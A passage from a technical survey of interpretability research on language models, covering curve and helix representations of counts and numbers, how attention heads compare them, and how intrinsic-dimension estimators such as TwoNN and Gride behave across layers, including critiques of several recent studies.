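| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Number size | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Qwen's high-twist heads for indentation have ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while its high-twist heads for number size score at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that Qwen's heads build an ordered curve for indentation, much as Haiku's do for characters, but only scramble number size. They describe Qwen's twist as 4 to 10 times as strong as Gemma's, but the scores in the table give ratios of 2.4 to 3.8 for indentation and number size.

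The typical head scores higher in Qwen than in the Gemma models, and the ratio of the highest score to the average is similar in all three. The maximum tends to rise with the number of heads, but Qwen's larger number (1,152, against 208 and 672 in the Gemma models) therefore doesn't fully explain its higher maximum.

The larger problem is that the twist score cannot detect a rotation. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would score zero. A high score means that the head stretched or dropped parts of the arrangement. Bassi and Tomar also looked only at queries, whereas the twist in Haiku is a relation between the queries for one curve and the keys for another. Their scores are therefore not evidence for or against a matched rotation in these models.

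The score can be misleading for bracket depth, because the average for depth 0 lies far from all the others. Eleven averages make 55 pairs, and the ten pairs that involve depth 0 have by far the longest distances. Any head that keeps depth 0 far from the rest will get a correlation near 1 and a twist near 0, whatever it does to the other depths. A closing bracket is also the same token at depth 2 and at depth 7, so its token embedding is the same at both depths. This conflicts with Bassi and Tomar's interpretation of the low scores, which is that the embeddings already put brackets in order because depth depends on the token.

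For number size, they found no orderly curve. The averages need four or five components, the plots show no clear progression, and the dictionary features' profiles are erratic. The low ordinality scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A perfect circle can also score near zero, because its first component rises over half the values and falls over the other half.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced each token's coordinates in the top three components with those of a token that had a different value. This cut the accuracy of their indentation probes by 0.49 to 0.67, while doing the same along random directions made almost no difference. Their conference abstract calls this causal confirmation, but the experiment tested only the probes' accuracy, not the model's predictions. Swapping coordinates along the directions in which the values' averages differ is bound to make a probe trained to distinguish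 those values less accurate.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Circles came up in work on arithmetic well before anyone studied line breaks. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that one-layer transformers learned addition modulo a fixed number, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, when they came to represent the numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then described an algorithm for the task, later named the Clock. Each number becomes an angle, and the network finds the point at the summed angle, using identities such as

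$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

This requires products of coordinates from two positions, which no linear map can supply. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks use another method, which they called the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint of the two points,

$$\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big),$$

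which lies at half the summed angle or directly opposite. An attention head can produce a midpoint simply by averaging, and the later layers have to deal with the sign and the varying length. Two networks with the same circles can thus compute with them differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such an algorithm in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 as a weighted sum of $a$ itself and of

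$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

With one period this is an ordinary helix, and they call the full version a generalised helix. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even. These fast waves are much harder to explain by smoothness than the slow waves of a count curve.

To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's version of the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. Using the right number's actual hidden state raised it by 8.34, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This test gives better evidence about shape than patching a count from one average to another,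 because it also tried competing shapes. For three other tasks, including integer division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the number representations probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

In GPT-J, the heads mostly move information between tokens. A few, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$ there, with help from a few heads, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. Restoring 20 of the 448 heads at the last token recovered 84% of the effect of restoring all of them. Haiku's boundary heads also perform the comparison, through their attention scores.

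A model may also represent a concept as a circle but do arithmetic on the concept without using that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months form a circle at the token that names the month. The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18. If it did this by rotating the circle six places, the result should appear there as a point on a circle of months, but probes could not reliably find such a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

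To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the layer-18 hidden state from a month question into a plain sum, the model usually answered with the unconverted total, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and never with a month. The reverse patch, from a plain sum into a month question, also worked. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, as it may for twenty months after October, patching from that question into a sum recovered the correct total (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model's difficulty with such questions is in converting the total back to a month.

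Feucht and colleagues trace the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons fall into groups that handle different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Steering along these periods changed the answers as predicted, but only after they enlarged the circles tenfold, so other parts of the hidden state probably carry the total too. These results are compatible with the earlier experiments on weekday circles, which changed the day at its own token and could work by giving the model a different number to add.

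### Comparing numbers on a straight line

Line breaking depends on comparing two numbers, so comparing two numbers in a prompt is a closer parallel. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two two-digit numbers was larger. PCA shows the numbers on a curve, but the researchers could change the model's answer by patching a single direction.

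One head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies it over. At the second number's position, the hidden state then contains

$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions that reflect each number's size. Six neurons in the MLP of layer 14 then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, some of them comparing the numbers within a range. Six more in layer 15 combine these into a verdict that holds over all the numbers. When Hindupur and colleagues held these twelve neurons fixed, patching the two directions had much less effect.

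Haiku also represents two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions when it compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Unlike Qwen, it uses curves and attention scores to compute the number of characters remaining. Qwen's head only copies, so its QK map doesn't compare anything.

The task may explain why a straight line is enough. Hindupur and colleagues used only pairs with different first digits, and Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the tens digit always gives the right answer. Qwen therefore has to distinguish only nine values, while a model that breaks lines has to distinguish 42 from 43. They also found some of the directions with distributed alignment search, which can produce illusions, although the head and neurons along the path make that less likely here. Their patches show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer,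 but don't rule out other routes through the network.

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ranking of 10, 15 or 20 items. When a network could also rank distant pairs correctly, its embeddings lay close to a straight line in rank order. For 15 items, the correlation between rank and position along the first component was 0.96. The network's confidence also grew with the distance in rank between two items, as people's and animals' confidence does when they learn such rankings.

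His explanation is short. Suppose the network compares items by their positions along a fixed unit direction $w$, and neighbours have to be at least $\gamma$ apart on it. Training also penalises long vectors, and anything off the line adds length without helping the comparison. The shortest vectors that work for $N$ items, numbered from 0, are

$$h_i = \gamma\Big(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\Big)\,w.$$

This contrasts with the account of Haiku's count curve, which attributes the bending to noise and limited resolution. The argument here includes neither, and without them the most efficient arrangement is straight.

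The theory fits the networks less well in detail. The gaps between neighbouring items were wider at the ends of the line than in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having one neighbour instead of two, but the solution above already allows for that and still has equal gaps, since moving an end item outwards only lengthens its vector. He analysed each network when its accuracy on distant pairs was highest, and with further training both that accuracy and the line deteriorated.

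Singh also checked a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The digits 0 to 9 correlated with a principal component at 0.81, and the months at 0.41. He interprets the lower figure as a sign that the calendar is a cycle. But with only twelve months and the best of three components chosen, a random order would reach 0.41 nearly half the time. He describes all these results as correlational.

### Matched curves in a second model

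The heads most similar to Haiku's boundary heads are in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) started with prompts such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They replaced the hidden state at "-word" with one from a request for a shorter sentence. This made the model ready to write the final word early, but the effect nearly vanished when they replaced the state after layer 18. Three heads in that layer, which the researchers call countdown heads, read the length from "-word", and their combined output is largest just before the sentence should end.

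The model can also infer a length, as Haiku infers a line width. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will have the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the hidden states at the closing delimiters with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. So the delimiters carry the length of the string they close, as Haiku's line-break tokens carry the width of the line they end.

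Inside the countdown heads, the keys for different string lengths trace one curve and the queries for different positions in the third string trace another. In two of the heads, each query is most similar to the key whose length equals its position, and the similarity oscillates on either side of that peak. The third head matches early positions with longer lengths, so it responds sooner. All three heads share keys, so their differences must come from the queries. Probes made from the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though the researchers picked these examples by hand.

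Matched curves have therefore been found in more than one model, but the evidence for a rotation is weaker here. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the curves only inside the heads, not in the residual stream, so the curves might already line up before the heads read them. Gurnee and colleagues measured both stages in Haiku and found that the head aligned two curves that had barely been aligned before. The newer comparison also relies on plots and cosine similarities after subtracting the average query and key. Subtracting the average key doesn't change attention, but the average query can favour some lengths at every position, and subtracting it hides that effect. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication.

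Anyone can download this Llama model, so another team could train probes for length and position in the residual stream and pass them through $W_K$ and $W_Q$. No published study appears to have done this for any model other than Haiku.

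## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of a layer

The methods described so far deal with one variable at a time, but a layer's hidden states carry many at once. The layer's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe all of its hidden states together, and you can estimate it without identifying any of the variables. It is usually in the tens or lower, even in models whose hidden states have thousands of coordinates.

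### Collecting the points

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, followed a typical procedure with five open models of about seven or eight billion parameters:

1. Cut text into sequences. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections of text.
2. Run every sequence through the model and keep the last token's hidden state after each layer. Each layer then has one point per sequence, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.
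3. Within each layer, compute the distances from every point to its nearest neighbours. They did this in batches of 10,000 points.
4. Convert the distances into an estimate of the dimension.
5. Repeat this with closer and farther neighbours, and look for a range over which the estimate hardly changes.

They used the last token because it is the only one that can attend to the whole sequence. Other choices measure somewhat different things. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged all the token vectors in a sequence. When they compared estimates with and without averaging in an image network, averaging lowered the estimates but did not change the overall pattern across layers. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, pooled the hidden states from every position, so his point clouds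 include differences within passages as well as between them.

### Two neighbours

The TwoNN estimator (Facco et al., 2017) uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. It assumes the points are randomly distributed, with constant density out to each point's second neighbour.

In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Once we know $r_2$, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it is closer than $r_2/\mu$ is the ratio of the two volumes, $\mu^{-d}$, so

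$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} \le \mu\right) = 1 - \mu^{-d}.$$

The density has cancelled out, which leaves $d$ as the only unknown. The logarithm of the ratio then follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio for point $i$, the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i},$$

or one over the mean of $\ln\mu$. A mean of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20.

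On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour at least twice as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is only $2^{1/20}$, or about 1.035, so the estimate depends on small differences in distance. With enough points, the standard error is still small. If the ratios are independent, it is about $d/\sqrt n$, or 0.2 for a dimension of 20 and 10,000 points.

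Larger errors arise when the assumptions fail. Haiku's 150 average hidden states lie along a curve, but TwoNN would give a meaningless estimate of their dimension. Each average has a neighbour on either side at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1. If each gap were 1% shorter than the last, the estimate would be about 100, although the curve is one-dimensional.

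Noise is the more common problem. If hidden states scatter slightly in many directions around a smoother shape, noise may account for most of the distance between close neighbours, and the estimate will be too high. Valeriani and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate on random subsets containing a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the points. Neighbours are farther apart in a smaller sample, so noise matters less. The estimates changed little between a half and an eighth of the points, and the researchers reported the results for a quarter. They also checked the density assumption and found that, on average, the density was roughly constant over the first six neighbours.

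### More and farther neighbours

Levina and Bickel had applied the same reasoning to more neighbours in 2004. Let $T_j(x)$ be the distance from point $x$ to its $j$th neighbour. Given the distance to the $k$th, the $k-1$ closer points lie at random inside that ball, and the logarithms of their distance ratios again average $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate at $x$ is

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

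This gives one estimate per point. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes two ways to combine these estimates, the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean. With $k=2$, the harmonic mean is exactly the TwoNN formula. Even for ideal data, the ordinary mean is too high by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, because taking the reciprocal gives too much weight to points whose logarithms happen to be small. For $k=10$ the excess is 12.5%. A larger $k$ reduces random error, but it requires constant density over a larger region, and the sum still includes the closest neighbours, which noise affects most.

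Gride, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves out the closest neighbours. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, it compares the distances to the $k$th and the $2k$th neighbours. There are $2k-1$ points closer than the $2k$th, and the $k$th is the middle one, so the ball that reaches it should have about half the volume. If $\mu$ is the ratio of the two distances, then $\mu^d \approx 2$, and $d \approx \ln 2/\ln\mu$. The exact distribution follows from the same volumes. If $v = \mu^{-d}$ is the smaller ball's share of the larger ball's volume, its density is

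$$p(v) = \frac{\left[v(1-v)\right]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. A computer converts this into a density for $\mu$ and finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k=1$ this is TwoNN again.

Raising $k$ lets you examine larger scales without discarding points, but if the scale is too large, curvature and changes in density distort the estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubled $k$ repeatedly and chose by eye a value where the estimate plateaued, usually near $k=32$. Halving or doubling that value changed their results only slightly.

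### Linear measures and small samples

PCA can count the linear dimensions of a whole cloud as it does those of a single curve, with a variance threshold. Another linear measure, the participation ratio, needs no threshold. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions share the variance equally, the participation ratio is $m$. For the curve $\gamma$ in six dimensions, with its second circle shrunk to half size and its third to a quarter, PCA gave 4 dimensions at a 95% threshold and 6 at 99%. The participation ratio is 3.2, and TwoNN would give about 1 with enough random points along the curve.

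The participation ratio is too low in small samples. After you subtract their mean, $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so the ratio can't exceed $n-1$ however many directions the full distribution has. Chance also makes the measured variances less equal than the true ones, which lowers the ratio further. For normally distributed data, the value $PR_n$ from $n$ points is approximately given by

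$$\frac{1}{PR_n} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

A cloud with a true ratio of 1,000 would appear to have a ratio of 500 in a sample of 1,000 texts and 909 in a sample of 10,000. With a true ratio of 20, 1,000 texts would give 19.6, so the bias is small when the dimension is far below the number of points. Two data sets with the same true ratio can therefore appear to differ if their sizes are different.

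### The rise and fall across layers

Valeriani and colleagues first measured this in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the estimate rose to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again near the output. The image models peaked at 25 to 32. The two larger ones fell to about 22 some 40% of the way through and had a second, shallower peak. (A smooth map can't increase the true dimension of a set, so a rise in the estimate needs careful interpretation.)

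Valeriani and colleagues interpreted the low stretch as a compressed representation of meaning, and compared the models to autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. In the protein models, the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives was about 0.8 in the low stretch and 0.4 in the last layer. In the image models, neighbours most often belonged to the same class of object at about the depth where the estimate dipped. An early test on Llama 2 70B gave a messier profile with three peaks, but a sentence's nearest neighbours most often shared its sentiment at the first low point.

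Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a peak in intrinsic dimension in all five of their language models. In four of them it began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When they shuffled the words, the estimate stayed low in every layer. The peak was absent in untrained models and grew as Pythia trained.

They read the peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model first forms a full grammatical and semantic representation of the text. Several results support this:

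- Points that are close neighbours at the peak are often far apart in the first layer, so the model has reorganised the input by then.
- Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words get worse through the peak. Probes that detect swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb reach about their best accuracy there.
- Sequences that are close together at one model's peak also tend to be close together at another's.
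- Classifiers for the sentiment and toxicity of a text reach nearly their full accuracy at the peak.

They also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average surprise at the next token. This is weaker evidence because the 15 data points come from only five models, each measured on three collections of text.

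Valeriani and colleagues found semantic information in layers where the estimated dimension is low, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it where the estimate is high. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this difference may be partly due to the methods. A trained probe can pick out the relevant directions and ignore the others, whereas a nearest-neighbour test succeeds only if the property dominates the distances, which is more likely when little else varies. The probes in the language models also stayed accurate after the estimate peaked, so semantic information may become readable to a probe as the estimate rises but dominate the distances only after it falls.

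In 2025, Joshi and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, again at the last token. The estimate clearly rose and then fell in the MLP outputs, and changed more smoothly in the residual stream. They also measured accuracy at each layer by converting its hidden state directly into an answer. On science and maths questions, accuracy rose most sharply after the estimate peaked. They suggest that a model compresses its representation just before it commits to an answer, but stress that the evidence is only correlational. When Pythia models did arithmetic, accuracy instead began to rise after a low point in the estimate, so a peak is not a general sign that a model is about to commit to an answer. Among models that did better than the baseline, the estimate at the last layer had no consistent relation to accuracy.

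Mabrok's preprint reports a similar rise and fall in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Size of hidden state | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

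The TwoNN peaks all lie between 19 and 22.1, although the largest hidden states are almost three times the size of the smallest. Some agreement is expected, because all six estimates use the same source of text and about 1,800 points per layer. In each family the larger model has a slightly higher peak, which fits the growth with model size that Valeriani et al. and Cheng et al. found. The two estimators also disagree by up to 8 dimensions on the same points, so the figure of about 20 depends on the estimator and sampling method as much as on the models.

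### How repeated words change the estimate

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, August 2026) showed that the choice of text can strongly affect the estimate. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states at nouns had a higher estimated dimension than those at prepositions in nearly every layer, but the nouns included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions about 43. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

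To find out why, Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 passages and varied the number of different final nouns in each set from one to 10,000. Hidden states for the same noun tend to cluster. When a set has many examples of each noun, a point's neighbours all come from its own cluster, so the estimate reflects how one word's hidden state varies with context. They call this the local regime. In the global regime, there are few examples of each noun, so the neighbours include other nouns and the estimate reflects how words are arranged relative to one another.

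Counting shows where the switch begins. With $N$ passages and $n$ nouns, each noun has $N/n$ examples, including the point itself. The farther of Gride's two neighbours, number $K$, must be a different noun once $K \ge N/n$, so the switch begins at

$$n = \frac{N}{K}.$$

For 10,000 passages and the 64th neighbour, this is about 156 nouns. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the results at six scales in Qwen3-8B and held in seven other models. Sets with more nouns had lower estimates in the local regime and higher estimates, up to a ceiling, in the global regime.

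The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, which is good evidence that repeated words don't cause it. Repeated words also can't explain the effect of shuffling in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, because shuffling a whole collection of text doesn't change how often each last word occurs. A second peak, in the late layers, appeared only in sets near the switch. Clusters overlap more in those layers, so neighbours from other words enter the calculation, and Osman and colleagues regard the late peak as an artefact.

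Ordinary text probably mixes the two regimes. About one English word in 20 is "the", so around 500 of 10,000 random sequences would end in it, while many other last words would occur only once. This mixture might contribute to the late second peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw, though nobody seems to have tested this. Multiple-choice prompts that all end in the same token are entirely in the local regime.

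### When linear and nonlinear estimates disagree

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of measure on sentences whose variety they controlled. Each sentence had 17 words and followed a fixed pattern, with one word chosen from each of 12 categories of 50 words. In the freest version, the 12 choices were independent. In the others, they chose neighbouring words in blocks of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. Every version used each word equally often.

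In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, TwoNN gave values in the tens that hardly depended on the size of the hidden state. The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to that size and reached the order of a thousand in larger models. Both measures rose with the number of independent choices, but the TwoNN values did not equal that number. They differed by about 25 between the freest and most restricted versions, while the number of choices differed by only nine.

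Shuffling the words within each sentence made the TwoNN estimate collapse and the number of components rise. In Pythia, the collapse appeared after about 1,000 training steps, just before the models began to improve quickly on language tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear dimension reflects meaning and the linear dimension reflects form (the variety among strings of words). They also compressed each data set with gzip as support for this conclusion. The compressed size correlated strongly with the number of components in seven of nine models, and hardly at all with the TwoNN estimate.

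Among the unshuffled sets, the TwoNN estimate rose with the number of choices, and the compressed size would too. Shuffling increased the compressed size but lowered the estimate. These two trends could cancel, so the lack of correlation between the estimate and compressed size doesn't show that TwoNN is insensitive to variety of form.

The collapse may also have a simpler cause: shuffling makes the last words more varied. Unshuffled sentences end in one of 50 nouns, each about 200 times in a set of 10,000. After shuffling, they can end in any of about 600 words from the categories, each about a dozen times. If the sequences have no full stop at the end, both sets are in the local regime for TwoNN. Osman and colleagues found lower estimates for more varied last words in that regime, though they tested only larger scales. Repeating the comparison with the last word held fixed would test this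 explanation. Cheng and colleagues' result on ordinary text does not have this problem.

A gap between the two measures can mean that the cloud is curved. For example, Haiku's character count adds one intrinsic dimension and about six linear ones. A cloud made only of independent curves like this would have about six linear dimensions per intrinsic one, but the larger models that Lee and colleagues tested have closer to 100. Clusters can widen the gap without any curves, because TwoNN measures dimension within a cluster while PCA also counts the directions that separate clusters. A 99% variance threshold for PCA widens it further by including many directions that each carry little variance. Recomputing both measures at several thresholds, and separately for each last word, would help show how much of the gap is due to curvature.

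## What a layer's estimated dimension does and does not show

When the estimated dimension of a transformer's hidden states rises and then falls across layers, studies usually conclude that the states first spread over more independent coordinates and that later layers compress them. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the initial spread is impossible because ordinary network layers can't raise the dimension of their input. Their proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to the last-token states that most studies of language models measure. Their experiments on what affects the estimates are more useful.

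### Why a layer can't add dimensions

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Such a function can stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of $L$. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual addition are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions.

The relevant notion of dimension is the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

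$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

The dimension $d$ is 1 if halving a small radius halves the share, as on a line, and 2 if it quarters the share, as on a surface.

The proof compares two balls. A Lipschitz $f$ sends everything within $\rho$ of $x$ to somewhere within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the second ball holds at least as much of the data as the first. Write $\nu$ for the distribution after the layer. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative for small $\rho$, reverses the inequality:

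$$\frac{\log\nu\big(B(f(x),L\rho)\big)}{\log(L\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log\mu\big(B(x,\rho)\big)}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log L$ becomes negligible compared with $\log\rho$, and the right-hand side tends to the old dimension. The new dimension therefore can't be larger than the old one.

TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride are all meant to estimate this quantity, yet their estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network. The theorem applies directly to convolutional image networks, because each layer computes its whole output from the whole output of the previous layer. The estimates rise there too, even when Schulte and Rügamer analyse one category of image at a time.

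Researchers often describe their estimates as lower bounds, because the methods tend to underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed this with 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, where the shortfall grew with the true dimension. Estimates that were always low by the same proportion could still show where the dimension rises and falls. But if the estimate rises and the true dimension never does, the proportion must vary.

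### The last token's state depends on the others

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They kept the last token's hidden state after each layer and estimated the dimension of these states with Gride at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, and Schulte and Rügamer count this rise as the same contradiction.

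A last token's hidden state depends on the earlier tokens as well as on its own state in the previous layer. For example, the prompts "I fed the cat" and "She hid the cat" start with exactly the same vector at "cat", because these models don't add position information to their embeddings. If each layer used only that vector, the two states would stay identical in every later layer. They separate because attention adds information from the earlier words.

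A two-token example shows how this can raise the dimension. Let the first token carry a number $s$ along a direction $u$ and the second an independent number $t$ along a perpendicular direction $v$. A head copies the first token's vector to the second position:

$$(s\,u,\ \ t\,v)\;\longmapsto\;(s\,u,\ \ t\,v+s\,u).$$

The pair of hidden states has two dimensions before and after, as the theorem requires, but the last hidden state alone goes from one dimension to two.

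The theorem does apply to the whole sequence, with the vectors at all positions joined into one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020), which Schulte and Rügamer rely on for this step, defines attention this way, as a map from $N$ vectors to $N$ vectors. It follows that the last token's dimension can't exceed that of the whole input sequence, but below that limit it can rise from layer to layer as attention adds context.

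Schulte and Rügamer mention that a hidden state depends on all the earlier positions, but they don't adjust the theorem for it. The same gap affects their analysis of vision transformers, where they measured a summary token. That token starts with the same vector for every image, so its dimension starts at zero and has to rise for the token to carry any information. Averaging over tokens, as Valeriani and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because the average at one layer doesn't determine the average at the next.

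Their appendix deals with a different complication, which is that standard attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs. Kim and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Let each token be a single number and let token $i$ be 0, so that it attends equally to all $N$ tokens. The rate at which its output $f_i$ changes with its own input is then

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N,$$

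where $a$ comes from the head's query and key weights. The variance can be as large as you like, so no single $L$ works everywhere. Schulte and Rügamer reply that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and this is enough. The pointwise dimension depends only on arbitrarily small balls, so the proof needs a limit on stretching only near each point, and attention is smooth enough to have one.

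Comparing last-token states just before and just after the MLP would still test the argument. An MLP works on each position separately, so the theorem rules out a rise in dimension between the two. A jump in the estimates there would come from the estimator, while a jump across the attention block could be a real gain in dimension. The test would work in Llama and Mistral, which run attention before the MLP, but not in Pythia, which runs the two in parallel.

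### Dimension zero and dimension at a finite scale

Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does cover last-token states. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite prompts, and each prompt and position gives one hidden state per layer. Any countable set has dimension zero. On this view, the hidden states have intrinsic dimension zero in every layer, and every positive estimate is wrong.

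A discrete set of points has dimension zero by definition, but we can conclude little from this, because the same is true of any stored collection of photographs. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because you can imagine a smooth path between two pictures but not between two words. That holds for embeddings, but hidden states also reflect context, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. The hidden states for those sequences could fill a region so densely that no feasible sample would reveal the gaps.

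Researchers usually defend the estimates by saying that they want the dimension at a finite scale. Cheng and colleagues say that the dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood in almost every real system, and they chose their scale by looking for a plateau.

The dimension estimated at a fixed scale can rise under a Lipschitz map. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one unit long and 0.00001 units wide, neighbours are about 0.001 apart along its length, so the width hardly matters and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 100,000, the ribbon becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the stretched width is large enough to affect which points are neighbours.

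Networks can stretch distances a great deal. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the functions' own constants. Seventeen layers that each doubled the ribbon's width would be enough to turn it into a square. The theorem holds however large $L$ is, because $\rho$ can always shrink further, but the distance between neighbours in a sample of 10,000 prompts can't.

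If "dimension" means dimension at a given scale, a rise from 10 to 20 does not imply that the model has started to represent ten more variables. It may have amplified variables it already represented.

### Token embeddings at two scales

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, measured how dimension varies with scale in the token embeddings of four models. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius $r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold this count grows as $r^d$, so plotting its logarithm against $\log r$ gives a line with slope $d$. A sudden change in slope is evidence against a smooth manifold of constant dimension. They also tested a looser hypothesis that allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it would for the ribbon, but not to rise.

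| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
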